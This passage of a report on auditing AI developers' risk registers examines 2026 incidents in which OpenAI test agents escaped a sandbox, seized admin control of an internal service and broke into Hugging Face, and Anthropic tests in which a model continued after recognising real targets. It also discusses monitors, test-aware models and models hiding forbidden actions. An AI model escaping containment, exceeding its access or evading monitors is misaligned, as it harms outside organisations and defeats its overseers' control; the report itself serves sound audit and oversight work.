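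The scenario therefore counts as underscored, or rated too low, in OpenAI's published documents. The safeguards they listed would have helped if OpenAI had used them in the tests, but the ratings did not require that. The Preparedness Framework also mentioned, among risks under study, a cyberattack that no human directs, so the two documents together contained every part of the scenario. No single entry combined those parts or placed them in a test, so a colleague could reasonably classify the scenario as absent.

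### Six weeks of warnings

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the break-in.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | An alert that responders traced to agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
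| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, closed the known routes and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | No new sign on record | Restarted the security tests |
| July 19 | Another alert from the same monitoring tool | Investigated, stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents reached the internet again on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. The July 5 repair resembles NASA's vent holes, because staff fixed the cause they had found and then ran the same kind of test again. The late-May observation belongs in the auditor's record of who knew what, since it did not reach the people who decided to restart.

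Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI published two accounts on August 26. The technical report states that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post says they "should have". An auditor would ask which wording the company's safety committee approved.

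OpenAI's defense is that it had tested the sandbox and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. That is a fair answer for May, when the event might have counted as a failure despite a sound treatment, but it is much weaker by July 7, because staff had already seen the treatment fail.

Whether the scenario was also unmitigated depends on what OpenAI's rules required on June 27. Its AI Safety Incident Response Plan set out how to judge an event's severity and whom to notify. If the plan classed unauthorized internet access by agents as serious enough to stop a test, the scenario was unmitigated, but if it had no category for such access, the alert was underscored. OpenAI's later remark that such behavior does not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories" suggests that the plan had no clear category.

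OpenAI has since changed the rule and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Columbia's managers had put the burden of proof on the engineers who thought the shuttle might be unsafe. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that when the sandbox failed again in September and a model reached the live internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff had taken much longer to find out about the previous failure.

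### The safeguards that were off

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the protections it gives customers, including filters that block dangerous security work. It had good reason to do so, because testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses the task. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

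OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. According to The Tribune, the alert in a later simulation came about 30 minutes after the first escape. Both figures probably overstate how well the monitors would have worked. For its investigation, OpenAI tuned its monitoring to recognize the kinds of behavior seen in the incident, and if the monitors in the simulation had the same tuning, they were tested on behavior their designers had already seen.

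Monitoring also adds compute overhead, which Constantin (2026) put at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That is expensive across a whole company, but OpenAI could have started by monitoring only the security tests, where it had removed the other protections.

OpenAI's own results contained another clue. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them work longer. A register entry could have listed "impossible task, long working time" as a cause, and staff could have addressed it by removing the unsolved tasks or letting agents give up.

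### Anthropic's record

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes a model that harms strangers during a test. The closest one covers AI systems in a position to sabotage important work. The threat models in Anthropic's Risk Reports may go further, so the policy alone is not enough to tell whether the company's risk documents left out this scenario.

Afterwards Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". The scenario was underscored (rated too low) if someone recorded that judgment as a rating before April. It was unmitigated if Anthropic's rules required staff to check that the test machines were offline and nobody did. The public evidence fits either result, so the verdict is not determinable.

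Anthropic's safety training was in place, but the filters and monitoring it uses for released models were not. The company acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. About three months passed between the earliest incidents and the review. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything either.

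Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that surrounds a model during a test. That is largely right for the third incident, in which the model stopped, but less convincing for the first. In all four runs of that test, the model eventually recognized that the system was real but never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A risk register would need separate entries for the open connection and for a model that continues after recognizing that a system is real, because a network check addresses only the first.

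The incidents also show how much a likelihood score depends on the unit. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000 per run, which scores 1 on the five-point scale that the invented hospital borrowed. If Anthropic repeated that many runs without changing anything, and the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one more would be about 95%, which scores 5.

### The documents that would settle it

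| Record | Verdict on public evidence | Internal document to request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published frameworks | Underscored, or absent on a stricter reading | Any rating of the research model made before July 7, and any written acceptance of its risks |
| OpenAI's handling of the warnings | Underscored or unmitigated | The response plan in force on June 27, and the log entry for that day's alert |
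| Anthropic's published policy | Not determinable | The unredacted Risk Report in force in April |
| Anthropic's test arrangements | Not determinable | The specification agreed with Irregular, and any record of checks on the connection |

The first request may produce nothing. When OpenAI announced its 2025 framework, it said that its Safety Advisory Group assesses residual risk and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The company never intended to deploy the research model, so the group may have had no reason to review it. The Frontier Governance Framework also includes a commitment to justify in writing the acceptance of a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If such a document existed for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, the auditor would check whether a sandbox escape was one of those conditions.

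Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so she would also need the version in force in July.

### How much weight the verdicts can bear

Nobody died in these incidents, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI's frameworks deal with far larger harms, and even the lower of their two thresholds is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The company could argue, as TEPCO did about its risk table, that an event of this size belonged in a different record, and the April 2025 framework mentions other protections against lesser harms. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control, one of the severe risks it assesses. A near miss for a listed risk should prompt someone to review the entry, whatever the damage.

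The evidence is also uneven. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of METR's report, in which the investigators explain that they concentrated on July 7 to July 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the scope of the incident. The account of May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, and the verdict about the warnings depends on that account. The Swiss regulator's account of UBS similarly began with the bank's own inquiry.

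Knowing about the break-in also makes the June 27 alert stand out. The on-call staff's advice was probably reasonable if they had handled 500 similar alerts that spring and only this one led anywhere, but not if they had handled three. The late-May observation depends less on hindsight, because the agents were already breaking the environment's own rules. To judge the response to the alerts, an auditor needs the full count. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log every such incident and investigate the worst, and that METR had already documented dozens across the major developers.

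## An audit procedure drawn from the cases, with a worked example

Several verdicts on OpenAI and Anthropic remain open because the documents that would settle them are internal. An auditor who can ask for those documents needs a planned sequence of steps, or she will read whatever the staff show her first. Each of the nine steps below comes from a failure in one of the cases, and each can raise a false alarm.

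| Step | Evidence to request | Sign of failure | Case behind it | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze a dated copy | A backup from before the audit began, earlier versions, the scoring guide | Changed entries with no recorded reason | TEPCO's later accounts of 2008 | An owner honestly corrected a mistake |
| 2. Look for scenarios under each heading | All registers, and the list of rejected scenarios | A heading without a specific event under it | Northern Rock; Britain's pandemic plans | The scenario is in another department's register |
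| 3. Match outside warnings to entries | Alerts, incident logs, complaints, audit remarks | A real event that changed no entry | OpenAI's alerts of 2026 | One alert stands out only in hindsight |
| 4. Check consequence categories | The blank template and a count of entries per category | No entry under the worst harm the work can do | Macondo | Another record covers that harm |
| 5. Ask for gross exposure | Scores before treatment, and the terms of each protection | A tiny score that depends on partial protection | UBS | The protection covers everything |
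| 6. Ask what record supports each estimate | The number of relevant trials, and any tests | A likelihood lower than the record can support | Fukushima's tsunami records | Good evidence of another kind |
| 7. Test every acceptance | The signed decision, its evidence and its limits | Only past successes, or tests of milder events | Columbia | The test is in another office's file |
| 8. Check postponed treatments | Every past deadline, and the interim protection | The date moves and nothing reduces the danger meanwhile | TEPCO's seawall | The work is late but interim protection works |
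| 9. Trace one warning to the board | Logs, minutes and board papers | The warning stops, or changes meaning, on the way | UBS; TEPCO | Directors heard about it in person |

The auditor should start the first three steps quickly, because staff may tidy their records once they know what she is looking for. The ninth step comes last because it requires a warning she has already confirmed.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts an auditor's evidence into four kinds: structural (such as policies), procedural (such as the designs of controls), operational (such as interviews and incident records) and technical (such as logs and code). Nearly every step of the audit needs both evidence of what staff should do, such as policies and control designs, and evidence of what they did, such as logs and incident records.

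Published guidance covers parts of this procedure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends that a register include its scope and assumptions, the methods staff used to find risks, and a history of changes, all of which would speed up the first two steps. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes fields for an owner, an action plan with dates, and the risk level before and after treatment, which the fifth and eighth steps need. Banks and other established industries offer less help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the 2026 revision of a leading guide to managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI.

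*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its own framework from checking whether the framework is good enough. The nine steps check both. An auditor checking only compliance would not have objected to the age of BP's register, because BP required only annual updates.

### An invented developer's register

Ellerby, an invented company, sells a chat assistant and agents that work on customers' files. It uses the hospital's five-point scales, with likelihood measured over a year, and sends entries that score 15 or more to its board, which must order treatment. The auditor announced her visit on October 5, 2026, and chose September 30 as the cutoff.

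| Entry | Category | Score | Owner | Treatment | Last review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents in a security test reach the internet | Schedule | 3 × 2 = 6 | Head of evaluations | Sandbox blocks outgoing traffic | January 12 |
| 2. An outsider steals a model | Security | 1 × 5 = 5 (20 before treatment) | Head of security | Two people must approve any copy | August 3 |
| 3. A user gets past the filters and uses the model's help in a biological attack | Public safety | 1 × 5 = 5 | Chief executive | Risk accepted | February 20 |
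| 4. An agent permanently deletes a customer's files | Customer harm | 4 × 4 = 16 | Head of product | Undo function, due in May, then August, now December | March 2 |

Entry 4 looks the worst. It has the highest score, staff have missed two deadlines, and nobody has reviewed it for almost seven months. It is also the only entry the board has seen.

The register that staff handed over on October 12 listed entry 1 under "harm to others" with an impact of 4, but the September 30 backup listed it under "schedule" with an impact of 2. The head of evaluations had changed it on October 8. He said he had reread the entry and thought it was wrong, which is believable, and the new version is better. But Ellerby had run its tests under the old version all year, so the auditor assessed that version and recorded the change as a correction.

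To look for missing scenarios, she used the four headings in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers. The headings are intentional misuse, unintended system behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Ellerby's register had nothing on social harms, but this was a false alarm because the product team kept its own register, with an entry on self-harm that had an owner and a treatment in progress.

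The register's entries on unintended behavior covered agents in tests and agents sold to customers, but not the agents that Ellerby's researchers use, which since May 11 have been able to edit the code that trains the next model. Nobody had recorded considering and rejecting that scenario. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a similar mistake by auditors "portfolio blindness", meaning that they examine the most visible system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before it releases a model.

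Next she collected warnings. The monitor on the test sandbox had raised 212 alerts since January. Staff had closed 209 as harmless, and her spot checks supported this. The other three, on June 9, June 30 and August 14, were real connections to the internet, and nobody had changed entry 1 after any of them. Three in nine months is four a year, so the likelihood should have been 5 instead of 3. Correcting it raises the score only from 6 to 10, still below the board's threshold, because the entry counts only lost test time as impact.

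The category therefore made more difference than the likelihood. Suppose an agent that reached the internet might break into another organization's systems, which has an impact of 4. The score reaches 16 if the chance of a break-in is at least 5% a year. At four connections a year, that takes only a 1.3% chance per connection, or about 1 in 80. The auditor could settle the score without knowing the true figure by asking a security specialist whether it could safely be put below 1 in 80. The specialist said no.

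The score for entry 2 fell from 20 to 5 because two people had to approve any copy of a model. She asked for a list of every copy and found nine. The rule covered six of them. Two of the others were copies of a model that Ellerby had already published, so stealing them would do no harm. The last was a copy of Ellerby's strongest model on a research cluster, where any of 35 engineers could copy it without a second person's approval. A thief needs only one copy, so the score of 5 was wrong even though the rule protected most of the copies.

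The file for entry 3 recorded 600 attempts by testers to get past the filters, all of which failed. That supports a success rate below about 0.5% per attempt. The owner expected ten serious attempts a year, so the chance of at least one success in a year could be as high as 5%. For the register's likelihood of below 0.2% to hold, fewer than 1 in 25 people who got through could then go on to carry out an attack. That may well be true, since an attack takes skill and materials as well as instructions, but nobody had written down the reasoning. The chief executive had also accepted the risk without setting a limit. She signed on February 20 for the model then on sale, and Ellerby replaced it with a more capable one on July 14 without repeating the tests.

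Entry 4 was sound. Since March 2, a lock in the file system had prevented agents from deleting anything until the customer confirmed the deletion. Staff had tested the lock in each of the 30 weeks since, and again the day after the July release. The auditor also watched an agent try and fail to delete a dummy file. The lock didn't depend on which model was running, so the new release was no reason to rescore the entry. The register still showed the score of 16 from before the lock, which was right even though the current danger was lower, because the lock was an interim measure. If the undo function isn't ready by December 31, the company has to withdraw the feature.

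Finally, she traced the June 30 connection upward. The on-call engineer had logged it as an agent reaching the internet, and the head of evaluations had repeated that in his weekly report. The risk committee's July 16 minutes recorded it as "testing delayed by two days". The September board papers didn't mention it, and the chair said he had never heard of it. Nobody had hidden anything. The entry was categorized under schedule, so the committee's form called for its effect on the schedule.

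### The findings as the auditor would write them

Readers need to know an audit's limits before they read its findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) began *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by disclosing that they had relied solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Ellerby's auditor would likewise begin by disclosing their sources and any veto over publication.

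> The auditor assessed Ellerby's register as of September 30, 2026. She read five registers, nine months of alerts and the board's papers, and interviewed eleven employees. Ellerby declined to provide the evaluation team's private messages. **1. Agents reaching the internet (critical).** The register put the likelihood at 1–5% a year. Agents reached the internet three times between June 9 and August 14, and nobody revised the entry. The entry also omits harm to other organizations, so the board has never considered it. Ellerby should score that harm separately and keep security tests paused until a second team confirms that the test machines are offline. **2. Theft of a model (critical).** The score of 5 assumes that two people must approve every copy, but one copy of the strongest model is outside that rule. The auditor found no sign of theft. Ellerby should delete or protect the copy within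 seven days. **3. Help with a biological attack (significant).** Ellerby accepted this risk on evidence from a model it replaced on July 14. The auditor does not conclude that the risk is high. Ellerby should repeat the tests and write down why it expects few successful users to attempt an attack. **4. Deletion of customers' files (no finding).** The permanent fix is late, but the interim lock works and has an expiry date. **5. Agents editing training code (significant).** The auditor found no entry for an agent that tampers with this code. She searched all five registers and the list of rejected scenarios, and asked the heads of research and security. **6. Reporting to the board (significant).** The risk committee recorded the June 30 connection only as a delay. Its form should have a field for what happened, placed ahead of the field for the effect on the schedule.

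The auditor included entry 4 because a reader who saw its score and missed deadlines would otherwise wonder whether she had overlooked it. Including it also keeps the head of product, who honestly reported a high score, from looking worse than colleagues whose scores were too low.

The labels follow METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would act against its developer. METR called an issue "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it was likely to change the report's main conclusion. The auditor in this invented example calls a finding critical if it would change who has to see a register entry.

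METR also gave separate ratings to the information, the reasoning and its own agreement with each claim. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found significant issues with the reasoning. Separate ratings are useful for entry 3, where the company may have reached the right answer from poor evidence. With a single grade, the auditor would have to either endorse the evidence or imply that the danger is large.

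A developer's thresholds need the same care. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both statements belong in a finding, because a threshold is supposed to trigger action before the risk becomes high.

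### How much to read, and when to call an expert

The auditor read all four of Ellerby's entries. If there were 300, she should still read every entry with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood, because the likelihood score may be wrong. She can take a random sample of the rest. If she samples 30 and finds no serious fault, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the rest have one. If she samples 59 and finds none, that figure falls to about 5%.

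She should also draw incidents from the logs and look for matching entries in the register, because a sample of entries cannot reveal a scenario that has no entry. If a tenth of real incidents have no matching entry, a random sample of 29 incidents has a 95% chance of including at least one without a match.

She should also ask whether the part she didn't read differs from the part she did. METR faced this question when Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. METR became much less concerned because staff had checked by hand that the unscanned environments looked no more worrying than the others.

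Small teams have little choice but to sample. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs on METR's new team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compared them with the larger teams of examiners stationed at big banks. A team that size can still do useful work if its report lists what it didn't read.

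The auditor can do much of the procedure without technical training, including comparing two versions of a register, counting the categories and following a warning through the minutes. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance as cheap, with conclusions that stay valid for a long time. Audits of models need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. That is a reason to begin with the records and call an expert once the auditor can state the question in one sentence, as with the 1 in 80 chance of a break-in.

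But some faults take an expert to find. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about Anthropic's tests for hidden goals, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. An auditor with only a checklist would have seen that the tests existed and that the model had passed. METR (2026) also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which used a small staff survey to judge what the model could do on its own. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. Spotting that problem took expertise in surveys rather than in AI.

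An expert may also warn her not to trust a log just because it shows few alerts. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a check for whether a developer's training may suppress evidence of worse behavior. A model that has learned to hide a forbidden action would trigger fewer alerts than one that hasn't, which would make the risk look lower in the register.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection, arguing that current talk of auditing AI developers is ahead of the science. Companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a developer's risk is low, which none of the nine steps could justify. It is much weaker against the findings about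 Ellerby, because most of them compare the company's records with each other, and facts such as the three internet connections don't depend on which theory of AI risk is right.

### Wording a finding about something missing

The auditor should report that she found no entry on sabotage by Ellerby's own agents, and list the places she searched. The company can then answer by producing an entry she missed, as the product team did with its entry on self-harm. She should not claim that Ellerby hasn't considered the risk, because she can't know that.

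Desk studies easily confuse a gap in a company's documents with a gap in its practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the companies' published policies against a list of criteria. It gives Microsoft 0% for having people designated to challenge management's decisions about risk, because the framework doesn't mention any. The score is fair for the document but doesn't establish whether Microsoft has such people. The study is more careful about Microsoft's internal audit, which gets half marks because the policy leaves unclear whether the auditors test how well the risk controls work or only whether staff follow procedure.

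A good finding also states what the missing item would change. METR noticed that Anthropic's list of assumptions behind its sabotage report left out the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. METR then named the conclusion that would be much weaker if that assumption were false. For Ellerby, if the heads of research and security told the auditor that nobody currently has the job of checking agents' changes to the training code, she could add that to the finding.

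### When the developer refuses access

A company can have good reasons to refuse a request, such as protecting employees' privacy or preventing a leak of its model's design. The auditor shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence of guilt, but she also shouldn't accept the company's assurances in place of what it withheld. She can ask for something narrower. For example, Ellerby might refuse to share a year of private messages but agree to share the on-call channel for the dates of the three connections. She can also offer to read the messages on the company's premises without taking copies.

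If that fails, she can ask a named executive for a signed statement, which is weaker evidence than the record but makes someone answerable for the claim. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assurances that OpenAI answered before the release of GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI goes further by providing for refusals. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

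The auditor should report what evidence is still missing and how that affects her findings. She can adapt the four questions METR asked about Anthropic's redactions: how much the company withheld, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the withheld passages affected any disagreement. If the missing evidence bears on a catastrophic entry, she should report that she cannot reach a conclusion on that entry, even if everything else looks fine.

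The terms agreed before an audit largely determine how much of this auditors can do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. The companies couldn't block the final report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It also acknowledged sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

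Anthropic's later agreement with METR is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees would get roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public.

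Formal access doesn't guarantee that people will talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an auditor who interviews staff after such a dismissal should expect less candor and rely more on logs and minutes written before the dismissal.

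Before starting, she should get the company's written agreement that she may publicly report any refusal, redaction or early end to the audit. Without it, a developer that dislikes the draft findings can stop the audit, and outsiders will never learn that it took place.
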